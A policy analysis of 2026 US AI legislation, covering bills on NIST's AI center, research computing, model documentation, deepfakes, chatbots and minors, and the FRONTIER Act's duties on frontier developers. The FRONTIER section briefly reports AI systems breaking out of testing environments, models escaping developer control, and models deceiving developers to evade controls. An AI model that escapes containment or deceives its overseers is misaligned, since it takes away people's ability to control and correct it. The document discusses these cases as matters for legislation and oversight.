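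The provision that might matter most in practice would give the center's director a place in any interagency process on AI policy that the Executive Office of the President convenes. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council. NIST is currently far removed from those decisions. The center would not have to publish its findings, so the public might never learn of a worrying result.

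### Money and staff for the center

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI, less than the administration was planning to spend at the time. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) sets out a plan to raise the center's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, which is 40% more than the bill's figure. Members of the House wrote to appropriators in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion the year before, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI.

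Babin, the committee's chair, told members in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps exceed even the $100 million in Obernolte's withdrawn amendment. The members who write spending bills can provide more or less than the authorized amount, but a low authorization probably makes it easier for them to provide little.

More money for the center also may not mean more for NIST as a whole. The same NIST presentation shows funding for its laboratory programs falling about 14%, from $843.9 million in fiscal 2026 to $729.2 million in the request for 2027, and House appropriators proposed slightly less than that. Under the bill, the center's work on standards consists of supporting those laboratories, so it could have more staff of its own but fewer laboratory colleagues to work with.

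Federal pay scales make it hard to recruit people who could work for an AI company. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary pay up to 15 experts as much as the Vice President earns. This would narrow the pay gap, although leading AI companies would still pay researchers far more. The center would also have to tell Congress each year about gaps in its staff that limit its work.

### Computing power for researchers outside the companies

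The CREATE AI Act would connect researchers to computers, data, software and models through the National AI Research Resource, using what agencies, states and private organizations supply. Most universities cannot afford the computing power needed to train or closely study a large model. Roll Call quotes Obernolte's worry that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies".

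The National AI Research Resource has advanced slowly, through small steps. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 defined it, and Executive Order 14110 ordered the current pilot in October 2023. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would have NSF set up the full version, but only if the agency's director determines that the pilot succeeded. The amendment doesn't define success or set a deadline for the decision, so a director who disliked the program could legally put off deciding indefinitely.

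Eligible users would include researchers, teachers and students at American universities and nonprofit institutions, as well as federal agencies and small businesses that have received federal funding. NSF could pay a nongovernmental organization to run the resource and could charge fees, but would have to keep a free tier. The size of that tier would depend on how much Congress appropriates, and the bill authorizes no particular sum. Companies and other agencies may contribute.

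The main safety benefit is independence. A university team with enough computing power can check a company's claims about a method, or publish a result that a company would prefer to keep quiet. However, the bill reserves no share of the resource for safety research, and academics might use all of it to make models more capable or to apply AI in other sciences. The resource also wouldn't give anyone access to a company's frontier models unless the company offered it. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies, among the bill's endorsers. The council's members have little to lose from the bill and gain a larger supply of trained graduates.

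### Templates for documenting models

Under McBride's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6461* (2026), the READ AI Models Act would have NIST write a template that developers could complete for each model, along with technical guidelines on which tests and measures to use. NIST would have to publish a draft or an outline and take comments for at least 60 days. Within 12 months of starting the pilot, it would publish the template and send Congress an assessment of the pilot, with a plan for making it permanent if it had worked.

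Most of the suggested entries are simple, such as the model's name, its developer, its release date and the date its training data ends. Evaluation results, including those on public safety, and the "model specification" would tell an outsider much more. The bill defines the specification widely enough to cover hidden instructions that shape a model's answers, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate its outputs. With that material, an outsider could compare what a developer intended with how the model behaves.

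But NIST "may" include these entries, so it could omit them. The template also has to be modular, so a developer could fill in some parts and skip others, and nobody would check the answers. *McBride Introduces Bipartisan "READ AI Models Act"* (2025), a press release from Sarah McBride's office, presents the template as a "nutrition label" for small businesses, schools and local governments, and says that large companies already document their models. A common format would be of some help to a school district choosing between two products, but the bill is unlikely to reveal much about the most capable models, because their developers can decide what to disclose.

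A template would make a later disclosure rule easier to write. Congress or a state could require developers to complete a form they had already helped to design. Large purchasers could require the same in their contracts.

### Marking AI-generated content

The Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act changed the most between its first form and the committee's text. Foushee's *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026), a version dated 21 April, would have required anyone offering an application that generates images, video or audio to put a machine-readable mark in its output. Online platforms with at least $50 million in annual revenue, or 25 million monthly users in at least three of the previous 12 months, would have had to show users the information in that mark and could not have removed it. The Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer-protection agency, would have had two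 years to write regulations and could have penalized violations.

Two months later, none of these duties remained. Foushee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8893* (2026) would have NIST support research on detecting AI-generated content and on "content provenance", meaning records of where content came from and how it has changed. The April version ordered NIST to set up task forces within 90 days. The June version allows but does not require them, and bars NIST from paying for them with money from its other programs. The bill specifies no new funding, so NIST may well decide not to create them.

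The April duties covered only audio and visual content, while the June research program also covers text, which is much harder to mark reliably. Standards for marking would help platforms recognize each other's labels, but would do little against a fraudster who uses a tool that adds no mark. The April version would have struggled with that too, especially for tools that people run on their own computers.

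Members described the bill as doing more than it does. Rep. Valerie Foushee's office said it would help "ensure Americans know when they are viewing or interacting with AI-generated content". Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, told the committee that the bill "will create taskforces". Neither claim is accurate for the June text. Voters who hear such descriptions may reasonably think Congress has required labels.

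The Congress of 2019 and 2020 passed an earlier law on this subject, the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks (IOGAN) Act (Public Law 116–258), separately from any defense bill. The act is named after a technique that was then a common way to make realistic fake images. Foushee's substitute would repeal its fourth section, which suggests that the new research program would take over that section's work. A law named after one technique dates quickly, and the 2026 bill avoids this by defining generative AI more broadly.

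### A public record of flaws

The flaw-reporting bill would have NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA build a system for reporting problems in AI systems. To prepare, companies, researchers and agencies would meet to agree on definitions of vulnerability, hazard, accident and catastrophe, and on how to rank flaws by severity. They would also develop norms on when to make a flaw public, since publishing too early can help attackers and publishing too late can leave users exposed.

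NIST would then have to create a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024) describes the earlier version as extending NIST's list of software bugs. The newer text, from the House Science Committee, lets NIST choose either option and would also let a university or research institution maintain the database. The bill sets no date for opening the database.

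The database could be valuable because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, and many products rely on the same few models. A hospital could learn of a problem that somebody had found in a bank's system built on the same model. Over time, researchers could see which kinds of flaws kept coming back.

However, the database would be skewed toward released products and away from models still inside a company, because outsiders can find flaws only in systems they can use. A system might also have many entries only because many people use it. The bill gives no legal protection to researchers whose testing breaks a company's terms of service, and it does not require developers to read reports about their models or fix the flaws.

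### The government's own staff and systems

Congress can give firmer orders to federal agencies about their own use of AI, because such orders do not directly require any company to change its conduct. The Advancing American AI Act, which concerns agencies' use of AI, passed as part of the defense authorization for fiscal 2023. The National AI Initiative Act had also passed in a defense authorization two years earlier.

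These older laws make newer bills easier to write. The National AI Initiative Act defines AI and has provisions on an interagency committee and a network of research institutes. The CAISI bill would add a section to that act, and the CREATE AI Act would add a title. The READ AI Models Act uses the National AI Initiative Act's definition of AI, and the flaw-reporting bill uses the Advancing American AI Act's definition of an AI system. Sponsors who reuse settled definitions have fewer terms to negotiate, and agencies do not have to work with several competing ones.

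Two of the June bills would extend this work. According to the House Science Committee, one would direct NIST to write voluntary guidelines for agencies that prepare their data for training AI. The other, the Workforce for AI Trust Act, would have NIST produce a national framework of the tasks, knowledge and skills that AI work requires, and NSF fund fellowships and training for people who build, evaluate and govern AI systems. The CREATE AI Act would open the research resource to agencies and congressional staff, partly to teach them about AI.

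Trained staff are useful under almost any future policy. An official who has bought and tested AI systems is better prepared to write rules for them, and an inspectorate would need many such people from its first day. A developer that must pass a test to win a federal contract may also apply that test to its other products. But an agency's rules for its own systems do not apply to companies that sell it nothing or to models that companies use only internally.

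### The complaint that these are studies in place of rules

Supporters argue that the government has to understand AI systems before it can regulate them well. In the press release on the READ AI Models Act, Obernolte said that existing regulators, such as those for medicine or finance, need information about the models in their fields. On this view, a rule written too early may measure the wrong thing, and a voluntary standard lets the people who will have to apply it find its faults first.

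Legis1, a website that covers legislation, reported that consumer advocates and progressive Democrats had pushed for binding requirements on content labels and safety, where the committee's bills offer voluntary guidelines. The history of Foushee's bill gives their complaint some support, since the April version had binding duties and its sponsor offered the June text without them. But the April version also gives some support to the committee's approach. It gave the Federal Trade Commission two years to write regulations and required it to consult NIST and the task forces first. Any labeling rule would need much of the research that the June text keeps, but that text drops the rule and its deadline, so the research leads only to reports.

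The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone would have to act on the findings, and the bills do little to require it. Under the CAISI bill, the center would assess whether companies adopt voluntary standards and what stops them. Low adoption would be the best available argument for making the standards compulsory, but the bill does not list adoption among the subjects of the center's annual report to Congress. The flaw-reporting bill calls for recommendations, but only on voluntary ways of sharing information.

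One clause in the CAISI bill could lead to stronger powers for the center. It lets the Commerce Secretary study whether to turn the center into an agency of the department or move it to another one. The study would include recommendations on "any additional authority the Center should have", and would have to go to the House and Senate committees within 30 days of being finished. The study is optional, so a Secretary who expected an unwelcome answer could choose not to start it.

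Lori Trahan, who wrote the broader draft framework with Obernolte, accepts part of both arguments. She calls the June votes "a real step forward" in InsideLowell's *House Panel Approves Key Trahan AI Priorities*, but says the center still needs authority to create standards showing whether a frontier model is safe "before it ships, not after something goes wrong". Six of the ten bills match provisions of her draft, which also contained safety requirements for frontier developers. Passing the six separately would get them into law sooner, but the safety requirements would then have to pass without the popular parts of the package.

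## Laws against specific harms to identifiable people

The bills of June 2026 put almost no duties on anyone outside government. A year earlier, though, Congress passed a law on sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, that can send people to prison and cost companies more than $50,000 per violation. Only two members of Congress voted against it. In committee, senators have since approved bills on chatbots that harm children and on copies of people's voices and faces. These bills also carry heavy penalties, and no one voted against them. Congress is evidently willing to regulate private companies over some uses of AI, and it is fairly clear from the texts and votes which ones.

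### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* on 19 May 2025. Its first part makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of an identifiable person online. The crime covers real images and "digital forgeries", meaning software-generated or software-altered images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. It does not cover obviously fake images, even degrading ones.

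When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher caused or intended harm, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the victim had not chosen to publicly expose what it shows. For a forged image they must also prove that the victim did not consent to publication, and for a real one that the victim could reasonably expect privacy. When the victim is a child, prosecutors need only prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse someone. The maximum prison term is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

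The second part applies to websites and apps that mainly host what their users post. Congress gave them until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal of an intimate image published without their consent. After a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The request must include a signature and a statement of good faith. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a failure to comply as a breach of its consumer-protection rules, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

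The Senate passed the Take It Down Act unanimously on 13 February 2025 (Privacy Daily, *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns*, 2025). It had passed the bill once before, according to Mithani (2025) of the news outlet The 19th. The House passed it on 28 April by 409 to 2. The two opponents were both Republicans: Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who called the bill "ripe for abuse", and Eric Burlison of Missouri (Caldwell, *House OKs Anti-‘Revenge Porn’ Bill Backed by Melania Trump*, 2025). Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, had worried about the bill's scope a year earlier, but backed it after some changes, according to Biblical Recorder, a Baptist newspaper. The main sponsors were Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The first lady campaigned for the bill and the president had promised to sign it, so Republicans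 had little reason to oppose it.

### Why a binding law met so little opposition

The act has features that sponsors kept out of the June 2026 bills, including a short deadline and a fine for each violation. Moran's incident-reporting bill has them too, and it attracted no cosponsors in its first weeks. The act and Moran's bill differ in whom they protect and whom they bind.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects particular people whose injury anyone can understand. A legislator who votes no has to explain that vote to victims and their parents, who may be watching. Roll Call reported that some parents who had told senators that chatbots drove their children to self-harm or suicide attended the markup of a later chatbot bill. When a bill addresses a kind of incident that no frontier developer has had yet, there are no victims to attend its markup.

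The TAKE IT DOWN Act also targets conduct that few people defend and that most states already punished. A platform can work out what the law requires, but a developer told to prevent "significant risks" may not know when it has done enough. Some of the companies the act regulates supported it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

Congress did not have to create a regulator either, because federal prosecutors handle the crimes and the FTC handles the platforms. That left no new agency for Republicans to oppose or the two parties to fight over.

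The act regulates people who publish images and platforms that host them, not how anyone builds AI. A company has no duties under it merely for training an image model, even one that can produce sexual images of real people. This is probably why the largest AI companies did not treat the act as a threat, although some of them also run platforms and must remove images as other platforms do.

### Enforcement since May 2026

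Criminal enforcement started first. In April 2026, an Ohio man who had used more than 100 AI models to make and spread sexual images of women and minors pleaded guilty to charges that included the new offense (Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). In September, a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison (404 Media, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The act allows at most three years per offense, so most of that sentence must come from other charges or from several counts added together.

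In June, the Justice Department also seized sites that published deepfake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) describes an October operation with French police against a site that sold hacked images of women and girls. The announcement does not mention the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and prosecutors have older laws against child sexual abuse material, so the operation is weak evidence of what the new law added.

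The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026 and opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore it. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. On 20 May, the FTC (2026) sent warnings to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC faulted the companies for giving victims no way to request removal, because the act does not prohibit the tools themselves. Its letter template refers to "potential violations" and contains no formal finding.

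In late September, the FTC was still collecting complaints, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how to file one. The agency does not appear to have taken any platform to court under the act so far, so courts have probably not yet had to settle two questions that the Congressional Research Service raised in 2025. The first is whether the removal duty covers forgeries. The criminal part of the act names forgeries separately, but the removal part refers only to "intimate visual depictions". The FTC reads that phrase as including forgeries, and the wording allows this, but a court that disagreed would leave AI-generated images out of the removal duty. The second is whether Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields platforms from many claims over what users post, gives them a defense. The act does not specify how the two laws fit together.

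### The DEFIANCE Act and the right to sue

Victims depend on prosecutors and the FTC to enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Since 2022 a separate federal law has let people sue those who disclose their intimate images, but it does not explicitly mention forgeries. The DEFIANCE Act would fill that gap. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the bill would let victims of sexually explicit forgeries sue individuals who knowingly produce, distribute, solicit or receive them.

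The bill therefore covers an earlier step than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, since a person could be liable for making a forgery without publishing it. The defendant would still be the user of the AI tool, not its developer. The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, after an objection had held up an earlier version in 2024. The House had not passed it by early August. Its main sponsors are Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat.

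### The GUARD Act on chatbots and minors

The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 to approve the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, lead the bill, which would ban anyone under 18 from using "AI companions". The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) defines these as chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or emotional interaction with the user, for instance by expressing affection or keeping up a character. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until they verified that each user was an adult, and a typed-in birth date would not be enough. The bill would also create criminal offenses for offering a chatbot that draws minors into sexual conduct or pushes them towards suicide or violence.

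The committee rewrote the bill before approving it, and the changes are a good guide to what its members would accept.

| | As introduced, October 2025 | As approved, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Users of any general chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Sexual content offense | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that poses a risk of drawing minors into sexual conduct | Offering the public a chatbot that engages minors in it or shows them such material |
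| Violence offense | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that encourages suicide, self-harm or violence by anyone | Offering the public a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors into them |
| Maximum fine per offense | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Attorney General's power to write rules | Any rules needed to carry out the act | No rules on AI development or deployment beyond the act's own duties |

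(In both versions, the offenses require that the company knew of the problem or recklessly disregarded it.)

Members narrowed almost every duty and more than doubled the fines. They also removed designing and developing a chatbot from the list of offenses and barred the Attorney General from using the act as a basis for wider AI rules. The resulting bill's severe penalties apply only to companies that offer a chatbot to the public, and only for the listed conduct.

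The one general rule that survived would cover every chatbot offered to consumers, whether or not it is a companion. The chatbot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and it could not claim to be a licensed professional such as a doctor or lawyer. Two months later in the House Science Committee, Lofgren withdrew a proposal that would only have set up a voluntary pilot on disclosure. The two committees are in different chambers and cover different subjects, but attaching the rule to child protection probably made it easier to approve.

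Members also had a political motive. According to PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026), lawmakers were sensitive to criticism that they had failed to act forcefully on social media. Despite the vote, senators did not agree on a method. In the same week, Cruz introduced a rival bill that would have companies set up family accounts for younger children but would not require age verification. In July, Mullin (2026) argued against Cruz's bill on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. The House had already passed its own children's package, which includes milder chatbot rules, on 29 June.

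### The NO FAKES Act on voices and likenesses

The same Senate committee approved the NO FAKES Act by unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. The bill would give each person a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance. IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) reports that people could license this right but not sell it outright while alive, and that it could last up to 70 years after death.

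This bill is broader than the others because it covers replicas even if they are not sexual or humiliating. A musician could sue over an unauthorized song that uses their voice. S&P Global (2026) reported damages of $5,000 to $25,000 per violation, or the victim's actual losses plus any profits from the replica. Online services that willfully fail to remove reported replicas could face penalties of up to $750,000.

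The bill's endorsers include the record labels' trade group, the actors' union and Disney, along with OpenAI, YouTube, TikTok and IBM. AI developers can support the bill because it mostly concerns what people do with replicas, and because one federal rule may be easier to follow than many state ones. The bill overrides state laws on digital replicas, but only newer ones, and Steptoe's tracker puts the cutoff at 2 January 2025. NetChoice, a technology trade group, complained that sparing the older state laws meant the bill would not create a single national standard.

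Three Republicans on the committee, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, raised free-speech concerns but did not block the bill. On the Senate floor, any one of them could stop it from passing by unanimous consent. Steptoe's tracker listed neither the NO FAKES Act nor the GUARD Act as having passed the Senate by 3 August. Like the DEFIANCE Act, both will lapse in January unless Congress enacts them first.

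### Free speech and the removal of lawful material

The main legal risk to the TAKE IT DOWN Act is a First Amendment challenge. The act restricts speech because of its content, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. According to the Congressional Research Service, the highest courts of six states have upheld similar criminal laws, most of them under that test. Those laws share several features with the federal crime, including a demanding standard of intent and exceptions for matters of public concern. These rulings support the criminal part of the act but do not cover its removal duty.

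Critics say that the removal duty will lead platforms to take down lawful material. A platform risks a fine of $53,088 if it wrongly leaves an image up, but is immune from claims if it wrongly takes one down in good faith. With 48 hours to decide, a cautious platform will remove nearly anything reported. The act gives the person who posted it no way to contest the decision. A false request could suppress a news photograph or a consensual image. Privacy Daily reported that encryption advocates also objected, presumably because a service that cannot read its users' messages cannot find an image in them.

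Supporters can reply that delay does the victim lasting damage because other users may copy an image within hours. A wrongly removed photograph, by contrast, can usually go back up later. The signature requirement may also deter some false requests. These are good reasons for fast removal, but not for denying the poster an appeal afterwards.

Sponsors of the NO FAKES Act accepted part of the criticism. According to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), earlier drafts gave users no formal way to contest a removal, and the 2026 version adds a counter-notice modeled on copyright law. The bill also penalizes deceptive notices and counter-notices. NetChoice still opposes it, arguing that platforms would remove too much. A counter-notice would suit the TAKE IT DOWN Act less well if it put images back online during a dispute, because restoring a real intimate image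 would repeat the harm. Congress could instead let the poster appeal while the image stayed down.

The GUARD Act raises a different problem, because a company cannot keep children out without also checking adults' ages. NetChoice warned that the age-check records would become "honeypots" for criminals. The committee's text limits what data companies may collect and keep, and bars them from sharing it, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for the bill but said he still had concerns about privacy and security.

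The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported fears that broad wording would stop children from using chatbots for homework. Limiting the age checks to companions addresses much of that concern. However, the definition of a companion can include a chatbot that simulates emotional interaction and discusses a user's emotional disclosures, which a general assistant might sometimes do. Companies facing fines of $250,000 may therefore bar minors from general assistants too.

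### Deepfake and chatbot laws in the states

States began passing laws on intimate images more than a decade ago, and almost every state now has criminal deepfake rules, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. State adoption is a rougher measure of bipartisan support than roll-call votes, but rules this common must have passed legislatures run by each party. Legislators across the country had therefore already accepted such rules when Congress acted, and Congress had state court decisions to draw on.

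Chatbot laws are newer and less settled. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes states acting while Congress has not. Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced by state legislators by August 2026. Ambrose favors parental controls and transparency, and argues that age checks and outright bans repeat the mistakes of social media laws. McQue's NPR story *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) describes technology companies trying to shape the state bills to exempt some of their main products. Companies that expect a popular bill to pass may find it more useful to negotiate the definitions than to oppose it.

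Minnesota banned nudification technology itself, whereas under the federal act the FTC could only ask the makers of such tools to provide a removal process. The ban would do more to prevent the images from being made, but Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block it within months. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the tools but considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

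### What these laws do for the safety of advanced AI

These measures reduce harm, but they do little about the most serious risks of advanced AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies whether an image comes from AI or a hacked phone, and regardless of how capable the model was. None of the four measures would require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities, protect the model's weights or report a loss of control. The GUARD Act covers only chatbots offered to the public, so it would not cover a model that a company used only internally. A catastrophe might also have no identifiable victim until it was too late for a lawsuit or a removal request to help.

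The GUARD Act could still give companies a reason to test their chatbots for harm to minors before release and to act on the results, because a company could commit a crime by recklessly ignoring such harm. A badly run company might instead avoid testing so that it doesn't create evidence that it knew about a problem. Prosecutors and FTC staff would gain experience with AI products and the companies that make them, but not with testing frontier models.

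The bill would also add a chapter titled "Artificial Intelligence" to the federal criminal code, containing only chatbot offenses. A later Congress could add other offenses there and build on the bill's definition of a chatbot. Congress would have to write any duties on developers itself, because the limit on the Attorney General's rules would prevent the Justice Department from adding them.

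## Where agreement stops: duties on AI developers and limits on state law

Senators approved the GUARD Act without a dissenting vote only after they removed the design and development of chatbots from its list of offenses. Members of both parties have also sponsored bills that would put duties on the development of the most capable models, but these have made much less progress. Neither chamber had voted on one by late September 2026, when Congress was leaving to campaign for the midterm elections, and any that have not passed will lapse in January.

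The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, joined them. The same six had released a much broader text on 4 June, the 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act takes up the part of that draft that was hardest to agree on, which pairs safety duties for frontier developers with limits on what states may require of them.

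### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The act would apply to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The duties grow with the size of the company, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
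|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department, and report catastrophic risks |
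| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, carry out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A company that broke its reporting or auditing duties could owe up to $1 million per violation per day.

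The size tests leave a gap because they require high revenue as well as high spending. A laboratory that raised billions from investors, spent the money on a powerful model and sold almost nothing would not count as "large". It would still have to report critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an auditor. If it never released the model, it would not have to publish a transparency report either.

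The computing threshold could also become outdated. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the scheme and review the thresholds at least every two years, but the bill text published by Trahan's office allows the Under Secretary only to raise them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, those models will fall outside the act, and only Congress could bring them under it. The sponsors were probably more worried about covering small companies. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Franklin praised the bill for covering "only the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models.

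The FRONTIER Act and its rivals propose six main kinds of duty or power, listed below from the closest to agreement to the furthest. The order is an estimate, because no vote shows how many members would accept each one by itself. It is based on who sponsors a provision, who has objected, and how far it departs from what companies and agencies already do.

### Whistleblower protection

A whistleblower protection law would stop AI companies from punishing employees who report dangers. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, lists whistleblower protection among the subjects that the June draft took from earlier bipartisan bills.

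This provision is the most similar of the six to the laws on intimate images. It protects identifiable people from conduct that few would defend in public, and it needs no new regulator. It doesn't limit what a company can build, and a company is liable only if it retaliates against someone.

The protection would also support the other duties, nearly all of which rely on a company to report on itself. If managers hid a loss of control, an engineer might be the only person able to tell the government. Staff have already shown some willingness to speak. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public in September with fears about their own products. But disclosing a particular incident that an employer wants to keep secret is harder than warning the public in general terms.

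None of the nine sections in Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act, the leading bill, concerns whistleblowers. The sponsors may have left out a whistleblower provision, the easiest provision to agree on, to avoid sending the bill to another committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records that the bill already went to two, Energy and Commerce and then Science, and neither usually handles employment law.

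### Published safety frameworks

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to publish a framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks and what level of risk it treats as a threshold. The framework would also cover how the company secures its model weights, responds to incidents, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The company would have to follow what it published, and it would have 30 days to publish a justification for any significant change.

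The June draft placed a similar duty on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) put the maximum liability for breaking the draft's safety requirements at $1 million a day.

A company that writes its own standard has a reason to keep it vague, because a vague standard is hard to violate. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by giving the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements, with a review every year. Companies could redact their transparency reports for reasons that include protecting trade secrets and security, so the public would see less than the government.

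Large companies have relatively little reason to fight this duty. OpenAI's own proposal for a federal law includes transparency reports that outsiders could compare across companies. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have also passed laws on frontier developers, so a company that operates nationally already has to prepare for similar duties.

Democrats control the legislatures of all three states, so these laws are much weaker evidence of agreement between the parties than the rules on sexual deepfakes, which almost every state has adopted. The better evidence is that three House Republicans sponsor a bill that includes the same kind of duty, although only as part of a package that would override the state laws.

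### Mandatory incident reports

Moran's bill on compulsory incident reporting attracted no cosponsors in its first weeks, but the FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would also make reporting compulsory. Every frontier developer would have to report any "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary. These incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

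That last item does not cover deception in tests designed to provoke it. The exception is sensible, because a company that had to file an incident report every time a test provoked deception would have a reason to test less. But developers are also most likely to notice deception during tests. A large developer might still have to disclose a worrying test result under its separate duty to report catastrophic risks, which includes risks from models it uses only internally, though a smaller developer would not.

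Real incidents have helped the case for this duty. When the bill came out, Houchin said that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". In August, Subramanyam responded to the hacking of Hugging Face after OpenAI lost control of a model by seeking a committee vote in September and new wording on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

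Incident reporting probably has less support than published frameworks, which describe what companies intend to do, because companies would have to disclose facts that they would rather keep private and that could lead to lawsuits or investigations. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports, which would probably please Democrats and worry the companies.

### Outside audits and licensed verifiers

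Under the FRONTIER Act, every large developer would hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it was following its own framework. Very large developers would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

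The company could pay its auditor, but neither could hold a financial interest in the other. Auditors have a reason to go easy on clients who pay them. For verifiers, the bill counters this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards. A verifier could keep its license by showing that it had found the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the company failed to carry out. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to put unwelcome findings in writing.

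It is less clear whether anyone can do the job yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the severe-risk evaluations, outside audits and comparable reports in OpenAI's proposal depend on methods that do not yet exist. Under the FRONTIER Act, each would-be verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The Under Secretary could license a verifier only after finding that its plan would "ensure" adequate safeguards. A strict reading of that requirement might disqualify every applicant, while a loose one would make the license mean little.

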